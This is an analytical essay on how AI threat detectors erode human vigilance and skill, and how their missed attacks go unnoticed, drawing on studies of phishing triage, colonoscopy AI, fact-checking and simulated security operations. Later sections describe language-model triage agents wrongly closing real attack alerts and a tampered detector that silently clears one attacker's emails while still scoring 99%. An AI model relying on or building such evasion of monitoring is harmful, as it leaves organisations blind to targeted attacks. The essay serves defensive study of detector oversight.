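Suppose 10,000 emails arrive, of which 2,000 are attacks. With no filter, attacks make up 20% of the emails readers see, and readers miss about 145 of them. If a filter blocks all but 81 of the attacks and none of the harmless emails, attacks fall to 1% of the emails readers see. Readers who adjust by requiring stronger evidence before flagging an email miss about 45 of those 81. If the filter then stops working and readers keep this higher threshold, they miss about 1,120 of the 2,000 attacks.

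| | Attacks that reach readers | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2,000 | 145 | 2,350 |
| Working filter | 81 | 45 | 127 |
| Failed filter, same readers | 2,000 | 1,120 | 127 |

Filtering reduces the number of attacks that get through on average, but when the filter fails, nearly eight times as many get through as with no filter. The filter would have to be down more than about 9% of the time before more attacks got through overall than with no filter.

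Readers could protect themselves by staying as suspicious as they were without the filter. While the filter worked, they would miss about six attacks instead of 45, but raise about 2,200 more false alarms, or 57 for each extra attack caught. Few employers would accept that many false alarms permanently.

The result assumes, among other things, that people can tell attacks from harmless emails with a sensitivity of d′ = 2. The professional analysts in Bono's trial scored only about 1.2 to 1.3 on the emails that Microsoft's agent had cleared. At d′ = 1.25, people using the best threshold would miss 9% of attacks when 20% of emails are attacks, and 89% when 1% are, so a failed filter would do even more damage.

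People may also adjust less than the formula recommends. If readers missed 7% of attacks without a filter and 30% with one, as in Wolfe and colleagues' original experiment on images, they would miss 600 of 2,000 attacks when the filter failed, instead of 140. People also may not weigh the consequences of errors correctly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when rarer targets earned larger rewards, rarity affected people's searches more than reward did.

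The calculation also treats all attacks as equally hard to spot. A real filter probably blocks the crudest ones, so readers would miss more than 45 of the 81 that remain. If the filter failed, the crude attacks would reach readers again, and readers would catch more of those than the calculation implies.

### Keeping the higher threshold

The largest number in the example is right only if readers keep the same threshold after the filter fails. Wolfe (2022) tested this in *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study with 803 participants. They judged images of skin lesions in blocks of 80, and either 20% or 50% of the images in a block showed cancer. In some blocks, they learned after each image whether they had been right.

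After a low-prevalence block with this feedback, people were more reluctant to report cancer in the next block. The effect was modest, but it was as strong in the second half of that block as in the first, and a longer delay between blocks didn't weaken it. When the next block had more cancers and gave feedback, people's detection rate was no longer significantly lower. If a filter failed silently, readers wouldn't get this correction, because nobody would tell them about the attacks they missed.

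Without feedback, low-prevalence blocks had no clear effect on the next block and didn't significantly raise people's thresholds during the block itself. Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts in experiments with feedback after every item, and they warn that such experiments may overstate the effect in real workplaces. Security staff can't get feedback on everything because, as *When experience does not promote expertise* points out, nobody would need a human screener if the right answers were already available.

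But many employees hear mostly about their false alarms and seldom about the threats they miss, because they get feedback only on the emails they report, and most of those are harmless. This could teach them to report less, although Wolfe's experiment didn't test one-sided feedback, only full feedback against none. Seeded tests, which mix known fake threats in with real emails, could counteract this by making threats less rare and showing employees what they missed.

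A total failure like the one in the example would also be hard to overlook, because the number of attacks readers caught would jump from about 36 to about 880. A partial failure is more likely to stay hidden. If the filter began to let through 20 attacks of a new kind, readers with the higher threshold would miss about 11 of them, compared with one or two at the lower threshold. The number they caught would rise from about 36 to 45, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary busy day.

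## Whether people lose the skill of detection

Readers who have grown less suspicious because a filter works well may still know what a forged sender's address looks like. The argument's third premise is that AI detectors can leave people without that knowledge too, either by taking over a task they used to do or by doing the tasks beginners would have practised on.

Four kinds of loss are easy to confuse. People may make less effort while an AI detector is helping them. They may lose a skill they once had (deskilling). Others may never acquire the skill. Or the organisations that employ skilled people may shrink or close, and then the skill disappears even though no individual has got worse at detection.

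| Loss | How to measure it | How quickly it could be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort while the AI is present | Compare the same people's work with and without AI on the same day | Within minutes, if a warning or a reward makes people try harder |
| Decay of a skill | Test people without AI before and after months of using it, alongside a group that never used it | Probably weeks or months of practice |
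| Failure to acquire a skill | Train some beginners with AI and others without, then test both groups without it | About as long as the original training |
| Loss of staff and institutions | Count skilled people, vacancies, budgets and organisations | Years, since someone has to fund, recruit and train replacements |

The times are rough estimates. A low score on an unaided test doesn't show whether people have lost the skill or are answering carelessly because they are used to having help. Paying them for correct answers, or testing them again after a few weeks without AI, would help to distinguish the two. Bono's trial of Microsoft's triage agent couldn't do this, because each analyst worked through only one batch of emails.

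### A month of checking news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each participant judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. Two of the four were fakes made with AI. The participant then discussed the same items with a chatbot, which used GPT-4o and Google searches to argue for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, the participant judged four new items alone.

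| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before it (average of three sessions) | +21.3 |
| New items after the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |
| Items before the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 (not significant) |

The 15-point decline was almost entirely on fakes. Accuracy on new fake items fell by about 13 points between sessions, while accuracy on real items barely changed. If participants had only become readier to call things real, their accuracy on real items should have risen, so they seem to have become worse at telling the two apart.

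The timing suggests that most of this was not a lasting loss of skill. A lasting loss should also have lowered accuracy at the start of the next session, before participants talked to the chatbot again. Compared with week 0, accuracy at the start of the session was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4. Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions, and suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue may explain the steeper decline after the chatbot. A lasting loss remains possible, since the 95% confidence interval for the week 4 change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

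The chatbot may not have caused the decline. No group did the same tasks without it, so boredom could also explain the result. The unaided test came at the end of a 40-minute session, for which participants earned $8 regardless of their accuracy. The researchers also used only 49 items across the study and don't report adjusting for each one's difficulty. If the last session happened to include harder fakes, accuracy on fakes would have fallen without any change in the participants.

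The researchers started with 55 items but removed six that the chatbot got wrong. Participants therefore had little chance to catch it making mistakes, and catching some might have kept them more alert. In the flight simulations by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored automation more closely when its reliability varied. A real chatbot makes mistakes, so its users might stay more careful than the participants in the chatbot study did, although some would also believe the mistakes.

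People are poor judges of whether they are learning. Eighteen of the 67 participants were sceptical of the chatbot at first but came to trust it. One of them complained in week 0 that the chatbot cited no sources, but by week 4 said it had taught them to check whether other sites carried the same story. That is good advice, but participants' unaided accuracy did not improve on average.

Rani and colleagues also looked for conversation styles that might teach people more. They had a language model label the chatbot's tactics, then compared these with participants' accuracy on fakes. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, not significant) but better on new items afterwards (0.29, p = 0.047). This may be because people learn more by working out an answer than by being told it.

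However, the researchers tested many such correlations, and a few would probably fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Guiding questions also correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversations, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers.

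### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

Better evidence about experienced professionals comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The work resembles threat detection because most of what the doctor sees is harmless, and nothing alerts the doctor to a growth that both the doctor and the software miss.

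Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, after which doctors used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Zhou's (2025) summary of the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

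The study has serious weaknesses as evidence of deskilling. It compared two periods whose patients differed somewhat. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the patients in the second group were randomly assigned to an examination without AI, and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had never been introduced. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

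The researchers were surprised that the decline was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

Some critics accept the result but dispute that it is bad news. In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as making sure the camera has seen the whole bowel lining. The doctors did find as many advanced adenomas as before, but these were too rare for the comparison to show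 much.

Van de Sande and colleagues say that reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions don't preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. That is a large exception, because reallocation and deskilling both make people worse at the part of the job the detector does, so they have the same result when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

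A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
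|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five found them more often and two found them about as often.

Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both results could be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline might therefore fade once people stop using AI. This fits the partial recovery between sessions among Rani and colleagues' participants.

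But there are other possible explanations. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to depend on it. The trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in finding them. And with only six experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

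Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors in Japan for three years, also found that the doctors' detection without AI did not decline. But doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI as in the group examined with it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, suggests that this is because AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the doctors kept their skill but used it less well while the AI was on.

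*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. On present evidence, a temporary decline in skill seems more likely than a permanent one, but it could still be dangerous. If a detector fails without warning, the people who might notice will have been relying on it until just before it failed, so their unaided performance would be at its worst.

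### Whether junior analysts still learn the job

Whether the effects are temporary matters less for beginners, who have no earlier skill to recover. In a security operations centre (SOC), some junior analysts who triage alerts later become senior analysts. In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, D'Hoinne and Shoard of Gartner, a company that sells research and advice to businesses, argue that AI could drastically reduce the need for junior staff, and with it the supply of people with the experience for senior roles.

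Gartner has published several forecasts along these lines:

- By 2028, a third of senior security operations roles will stay vacant for more than a year, according to D’Hoinne and Shoard.
- By 2030, 75% of SOC teams will have experienced an erosion of foundational analysis skills. Shoard made this prediction in Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025).
- By 2030, one company in two will be permanently short of skilled people for two or more essential jobs, according to Gartner's *AI’s Double-Edged Sword*. This forecast covers all kinds of work, not just security.

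These numbers are predictions, though people sometimes repeat them as measurements, and Gartner gives no data or method for them in these articles. The 75% figure also comes without a definition of erosion, so a team that has become slightly slower might count the same as one that can no longer investigate an attack. Unless someone tests analysts' skills today, nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether the prediction came true.

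The argument behind the forecasts is more useful than the numbers. It depends on three assumptions: that AI will take work away from junior analysts, that this work would have taught them what senior analysts need to know, and that they won't learn it another way.

AI may take away less practice than it seems to, because some of the alerts it processes would otherwise have gone uninvestigated for lack of time. But an organisation can use AI to employ fewer junior staff instead of working through the backlog, and D'Hoinne and Shoard say that efficiency programmes and shrinking budgets are driving much of the automation.

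It is also uncertain how much analysts learn from triage. Nearly all the emails that employees report are harmless, and an analyst who wrongly closes a real attack may never find out. People need feedback to improve, so triage is probably poor training for spotting rare attacks. It may be better for learning what is normal, such as which supplier always sends badly formatted invoices and which server restarts every Sunday. Senior analysts need this knowledge to recognise when something is odd, and Shoard lists knowledge of the organisation among the advantages people still have over machines.

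The Norwegian trial offers some evidence about less experienced staff, though in a different job. Its seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and did no worse afterwards than before. But each had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, so none was learning the task from scratch with AI. An average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. They might have improved over that time without AI, so the lack of a significant change could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have.

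Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter in the same correspondence as van de Sande and colleagues, give a reason to worry about complete beginners. Doctors' eyes travel less over the image when AI is marking it, which suggests that they wait for a mark instead of searching systematically. Someone who trained this way might never learn to search as a good unaided doctor does. A junior analyst who always starts from an AI's summary of an alert might similarly never learn which logs to open first.

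A security operations center (SOC) could test whether analysts are losing the skill of detection by asking them to assess old alerts with known outcomes, without AI. It could then compare analysts who trained before automation with those who trained after it, matched by length of service. It could also track how many junior analysts it employs and how long they take to reach senior roles. These figures would show whether fewer people were being trained for senior roles, though a fall in junior posts would not prove a loss of skill.

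The skill could also move elsewhere rather than disappear. Shoard expects human expertise in analysing threats to concentrate at vendors and outsourced providers. Those companies see attacks on many customers, so their analysts might get more practice than anyone at a single organisation could. But the people best able to find what a detector misses would then often work for the company that sells it.

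### Fact-checking organisations

Much of the professional skill in detecting misinformation is in fact-checking organisations, and their number has begun to fall. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), from the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. More than 30 projects stopped publishing in 2025 and only 10 started. It was the first year in the lab's records in which closures outnumbered openings three to one. The total is still more than twice the roughly 180 projects that existed at the end of 2016.

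Staffing has worsened more sharply. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) is based on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries.

| Full-time staff | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that added staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Organisations that cut staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |

These figures count organisations, so they don't show how many fact-checkers have left the profession. The organisations that remain also cover fewer subjects. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56% in a year, and the share covering every other topic in the survey fell too.

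Most of the identifiable causes of the decline in fact-checking are decisions about money and policy. Meta's average share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, the year it ended its US fact-checking programme. TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. The International Fact-Checking Network also blames the end of funding from USAID, the US government's aid agency, for lower spending on media worldwide. Logically Facts, an Irish organisation, stopped publishing after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok, according to Ryan. The Washington Post dropped its fact-checking column after almost 20 years when its author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout.

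Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with volunteers, not AI. The company's oversight board has warned that the volunteers' notes can't adequately replace professional fact-checking and urged Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

AI may have contributed by taking readers away. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, reports that the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, said at a conference in June 2026 that AI-generated summaries and monopolistic platforms had undercut fact-checkers' business models. Holan did not quantify the effect. In the network's survey, 62% of organisations said their audience grew in 2025 and only 14% said it shrank, which doesn't suggest a general loss of readers to AI. A larger audience may still bring in less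 money, especially if people watch short videos on social media instead of visiting the fact-checker's website.

Fact-checkers also show little sign of handing their own judgment to AI. More than half of the organisations have built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation. But the share that expect AI to take the leading role within three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%.

If fact-checking continued to shrink, AI detectors could get worse as well. In a small test that Rani and colleagues ran before their main study, their chatbot judged every news item correctly when it had the image and could search the web for the headline. When it had only the headline, it got none right and usually declined to answer. Newer models' training data covers more, but it can't include whether a dam burst this morning, so they still need a report from someone who has checked.

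## How a mistaken detector goes unnoticed

The argument's fourth premise is that a detector gives no sign when it misses something. Analysts investigate what it flags but seldom recheck what it clears, so its records may not show that it has got worse, even when nobody has tampered with it.

### Why misses leave no record

Organisations mostly measure detectors on the items those detectors flagged. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that looks for attacks in companies' use of AI agents. Of the sessions it flagged, analysts labelled 34% as real threats and 49% as false alarms. The other 17% contained real attack behaviour that did no harm, mostly from security staff testing their own company's defences. Those labels cover only flagged sessions, so analysts cannot tell from them how many attacks the system missed.

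Researchers who write detection rules for email have the same problem. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) explains its choice of precision-based measures by saying that "we don't know what we don't know". It scores each rule by averaging the rule's precision with the share of its flagged emails that are malicious and that no other rule caught. This rewards rules for catching attacks that other rules miss, but a rule that flagged one such email and nothing else would get a perfect score, however many attacks it let through.

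A detector can also get a perfect score by giving no verdict on the hard cases. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested ModelScan, a tool that checks AI model files for security threats, on 135 families of files. ModelScan had perfect precision and recall on the 67 families it classified but gave no verdict on the other 68.

Some missed attacks are discovered later, because break-ins have consequences. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%, often to demand a ransom. The median time before detection was 14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage.

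Feedback this late may be useless for correcting the detector. Intrusions involving one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. By the time they learn of the attack, they may no longer have a record of the event the detector wrongly cleared. Mandiant's figures also exclude undiscovered intrusions.

### When a failure looks like a quiet day

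Suppose a company's systems produce 100,000 events a day, of which 20 are attacks. The share of attacks the detector catches falls from 90% to 50%, while false alarms stay at 82 a day.

| | Recall 90% | Recall 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 18 | 10 |
| Attacks missed | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | 82 | 82 |
| Precision | 18% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 99.92% | 99.91% |

The company can't see the second row. It sees 10 true alerts instead of 18, as it would if the detector still worked and only 11 attacks had arrived. Precision would fall in that case too. If attacks arrive at random and average 20 a day, a detector with 90% recall will produce 10 or fewer true alerts on about one day a month.

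If the number of alerts stayed low for weeks, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the company still couldn't tell from the count whether the detector had failed or the attackers had gone elsewhere, because the number of true alerts depends on both the number of attacks and the detector's recall (the share of attacks it catches).

To find out, analysts could review closed events at random. At 50% recall, about one closed event in 10,000 is an attack, so the chance that n random reviews include no attack is

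(1 − 1/10,000)^n

By the rule of three, a reviewer needs to examine about 3/p items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of something that occurs at rate p. For a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 events, that is about 30,000 reviews, which would take 500 hours at one minute per event.

Finding one miss wouldn't prove that the detector had got worse, either. At 90% recall it still misses two attacks a day, so 30,000 reviews would include at least one of these misses 45% of the time. Telling the two levels of recall apart with a 5% risk of error each way would take roughly 90,000 reviews. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every attack they open. If they caught only 54%, as analysts did with the planted misses in Bono's trial, finding even one miss would take about 55,000 reviews.

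Auditing takes far less work where attacks are common. About 12% of the emails that Microsoft's employees report are malicious, so if the triage agent has 80% precision and recall, around one in 37 of the emails it clears is an attack. A random sample of about 110 cleared emails would probably include one. If reviewers recognised 54% of the attacks they saw, they would need to check about 200 emails to have the same chance of finding one. An organisation could do this many reviews every week. For raw network events, it would need a better method than random sampling, such as comparing the detector's results with those of a second detector.

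### Counting misses in a simulated company

In a simulation, the researcher knows where every attack is. Canale (2026) simulated a large company's systems in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, based on what Google has published about its own. The standard version has 200 staff and produces about 415,000 events a day. It includes 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

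Conventional software first combines suspicious signals into alerts. A language model then decides whether to close each alert after reading it, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background on the people and devices involved. One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale counts an attack as lost only if the model closes all of them. In the main test of this step, which covered two simulated days, the conventional software caught 39 of 73 attacks.

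| | Attacks that reach analysts (of 73) | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 39 | 32.7 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 2.7 | 88% |
| Flash-Lite with limits on what it may close | 28 | 7.3 | 80% |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 3.3 | 88% |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but Gemini 4 also missed 12 of the 39 attacks (31%) and Flash-Lite missed 17 (44%). In a real company, analysts would have noticed mainly the drop in false alarms and the rise in precision from 57% to 88%. They could have assumed that fewer attacks were detected because fewer had occurred.

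Canale then used fixed rules to limit which alerts the model could close. In the simplest version, the model could close an alert only if it gave at least 90% confidence and the conventional software's risk score was below 0.9. This rule caught 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had missed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. The confidence requirement only helps if the model's stated confidence varies with its accuracy. Small models that Canale trained for the task gave 90% confidence in every answer, so the requirement never stopped them from closing an alert.

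The full design left fewer decisions to the model. Rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only with at least 90% confidence. Better conventional software also linked related people, devices and programs, so a single attack tended to raise several alerts.

In three simulated runs, this software caught 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on that output, and Gemini 4 lost none of them while cutting false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. But zero losses in 25 is weak evidence, because the true loss rate could be as high as 12% by the rule of three. When Canale generated three new runs, Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its output.

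Over the first three runs, the limits on closing alerts prevented four attacks from being missed, but Canale found a larger effect from the better conventional software. In one run, Gemini 4 kept an alert open for 37% of all attacks when it worked behind the simpler software and 67% when it worked behind the better one, with equally few false alarms. Across the three runs, Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

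More attacks were missed before anything reached the model. In the same three runs, 82 of the 209 attacks never raised an alert. Most were of types that Canale had held back while tuning the software, which caught 88% of the familiar types and only 17% of the others. A company would still get no alert about those attacks even if it limited its language model perfectly.

The simulation shows that a filter can fail in this way, but not how often real filters do. The runs with a language model had about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people, far more than a real company would face. Every simulated system also kept good logs, so Canale calls the positive results best cases. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's software detected the staged attackers only once within its limit of ten false alarms a day.

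### When a search finds nothing

A second experiment suggests why language models close alerts about real attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed logs from a four-day attack scenario and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, triage 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack. The model could search the logs for more evidence, and the researchers compared five common ways of organising its work. It dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts under every approach, and 70% under the worst.

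The model often took an empty search result as a sign that an alert was harmless. Under one approach, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing, but most alerts are harmless, so dismissing them is usually correct. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones, so a manager who spot-checked a few would probably be reassured.

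Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one approach, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which separate instances of the model propose a verdict, challenge it and make the final decision. The system dismisses an alert only if it has found positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier approaches. A perfect system would have sent 18.0%, the share of alerts caused by attacks.

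On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first instance working alone caught 93% of attack alerts, the same as the full system. The challenge and the final decision mainly removed false alarms. The new instructions about evidence, or the system's tidier records of search results, may therefore have reduced misses more than the debate between instances did.

The 3.1% figure might not hold for other attacks. Two kinds of web-server scanning accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and the new system missed all three alerts from a third kind of scanning. On a second scenario from the same family of datasets, it caught 95% of attack alerts. These percentages are shares of alerts, whereas Canale's study reported shares of attacks. An analyst who received any one of the 225 alerts might have uncovered the whole attack.

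### How a detector's errors build up

A detector that worked well at launch can get worse because the data it examines changes, a change researchers call drift. Canale's conventional software treated any program that was new to the company as suspicious. When simulated staff began installing 300 new harmless programs a day, being new was no longer a useful sign of an attack, and the software's recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

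A detector's overall score can stay high even as the malware it faces becomes less like the malware it was trained on. Canale also trained a classifier on three months of real malware and tested it on the next eleven. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks malware above harmless files, never fell below 0.9986 out of 1. Over the same period, malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of this unfamiliar malware, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% of the familiar kind.

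Monthly retraining on correct labels kept the classifier's recall at 96% or more, but retraining a detector on its own verdicts can make its errors worse. Suppose ten attacks of a new kind arrive each day, and the detector catches two and clears eight. After 30 days, the records contain 60 of these events labelled as attacks and 240 labelled as harmless. A new model trained on these records might start clearing all ten, because four out of five are labelled harmless. A test against the same records would then count the 240 missed attacks as correct verdicts.

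Something similar happens when people maintain detection rules by hand. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which stops it from raising an alert in certain circumstances. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added.

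Dhananjeyan and U suggest that this is because analysts reconsider a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt them to reconsider it. Maintainers also didn't seem to prioritize the riskiest exclusions, since exclusions lasted about as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique as when other rules covered it too. The researchers couldn't check whether the excluded activity was harmless in any particular company, so many exclusions may be sensible.

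### Errors that many organisations share

One SigmaHQ rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component that both backup software and ransomware use. In October 2022 its maintainers excluded every program in the Program Files folders and left a note asking users to list their own backup programs instead. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later, and any organisation that copies the rule without editing it gets no alert from it when ransomware runs from those folders.

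Organisations that use the same AI model could share blind spots, which would make them less able to warn each other about missed attacks. Warnings from outsiders are one of the few sources of feedback on misses, and they alerted the victims in a third of Mandiant's cases. Suppose someone uses the same attack on three companies whose detectors each have 90% recall. If the detectors' errors are independent, all three will miss the attack 0.1% of the time, and otherwise at least one company can warn the others. If the detectors make identical errors, all three will miss it 10% of the time, and a company that asks the others will learn only that they haven't detected anything either.

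The five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues compared all missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. Given their individual miss rates, they would have had only about nine misses in common if their errors had been independent. Some of the overlap must come from alerts that are hard for any system, and three of the attack alerts were indistinguishable from harmless log entries. All five approaches also used GPT-4.1, so the experiment can't show how much an organisation would gain by using a different model from everyone else.

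### Trusted detectors and fake images

The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes a paradox about software that detects AI-generated images, audio and video. As a detector improves, people trust it more, so they are more likely to believe the fakes it misses. Young and colleagues conclude that the fakes that the most trusted detectors miss are likely to do the most damage. They speculate that proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate on material from known AI generators if nobody is trying to fool them.

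The paradox applies to each miss, so it doesn't imply that better detectors do more harm in total. Suppose half of the images a newspaper receives are fake. A detector that is 80% accurate on both real and fake images passes 20 of every 100 fakes, and an editor should be 80% sure that any image it passes is real. A detector that is 95% accurate passes five, and the editor should be 95% sure. The editor has a little more reason to trust each missed fake, but only a quarter as many get through.

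The total harm can increase if people act only once they are confident enough. If the newspaper prints an image only when it is at least 90% sure the image is real, it will print nothing based on the first detector alone. With the second, it will print 95 of every 100 real images, but also five of every 100 fakes. Being able to print the real images may be worth printing some fakes if the pictures show a village fair, but may do far more harm than good if they show a missile strike.

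In September 2026, X's chatbot Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photograph, and Microsoft's Copilot answered that there wasn't enough evidence to decide. Users mocked Grok, so many of them evidently didn't believe it. But if everyone had accepted Grok's verdict, the mistake probably wouldn't have become news. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often people believe a wrong verdict.

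Chatbots can give misinformation even after fact-checkers have published a correction. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the same subjects.

Human fact-checkers may also rely on AI detectors. Two days after the story about Grok, Ed Payne of Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, examined an image of Trump, Xi and several technology executives toasting at a black-tie event. Payne concluded that it was AI-generated, citing online detection tools and saying that searches for the image had found no credible results. If the tools had missed the fake, those searches would have been the main remaining evidence that the image wasn't real.

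## How a subverted detector goes unnoticed

An attacker who can influence a detector only needs it to miss the email or program they send. Ordinary errors occur wherever a detector happens to be weak, and most help no one in particular, but a subverted detector fails where someone wants it to and works well elsewhere. It may therefore have good average accuracy and still miss an attack prepared for it.

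### A detector that scores 99%

Suppose two companies each test an email detector on 1,000 known attacks, and both detectors catch 990. One of them misses about 1% of every kind of attack. Someone has tampered with the other so that it also clears every attack that imitates one particular supplier. If such emails make up one in 10,000 attacks, the chance that a random test of 1,000 attacks includes none is

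(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

Even if the test included one, the tampered detector's recall would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. The attacker then sends 20 emails that imitate the supplier.

| | Mistaken detector | Subverted detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the test | 99% | 99% |
| Expected number of the 20 emails that get through | 0.2 | 20 |
| Chance that the detector flags at least one | Almost 100% | 0% |

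If a detector flagged even one of the attacker's 20 emails, analysts could search for similar messages and would probably uncover the whole campaign. The subverted detector flags none of them. If the company rechecked a random 1% of cleared emails, it would have an 18% chance of checking at least one of the 20, or a 1% chance if the attacker had sent only one.

Real detectors' accidental errors are less evenly spread than this. For instance, the conventional software in Canale's simulation missed most attacks of the types it hadn't been tuned on. An attacker who finds such a gap can use it as well as one who created it.

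### Ways to subvert a detector

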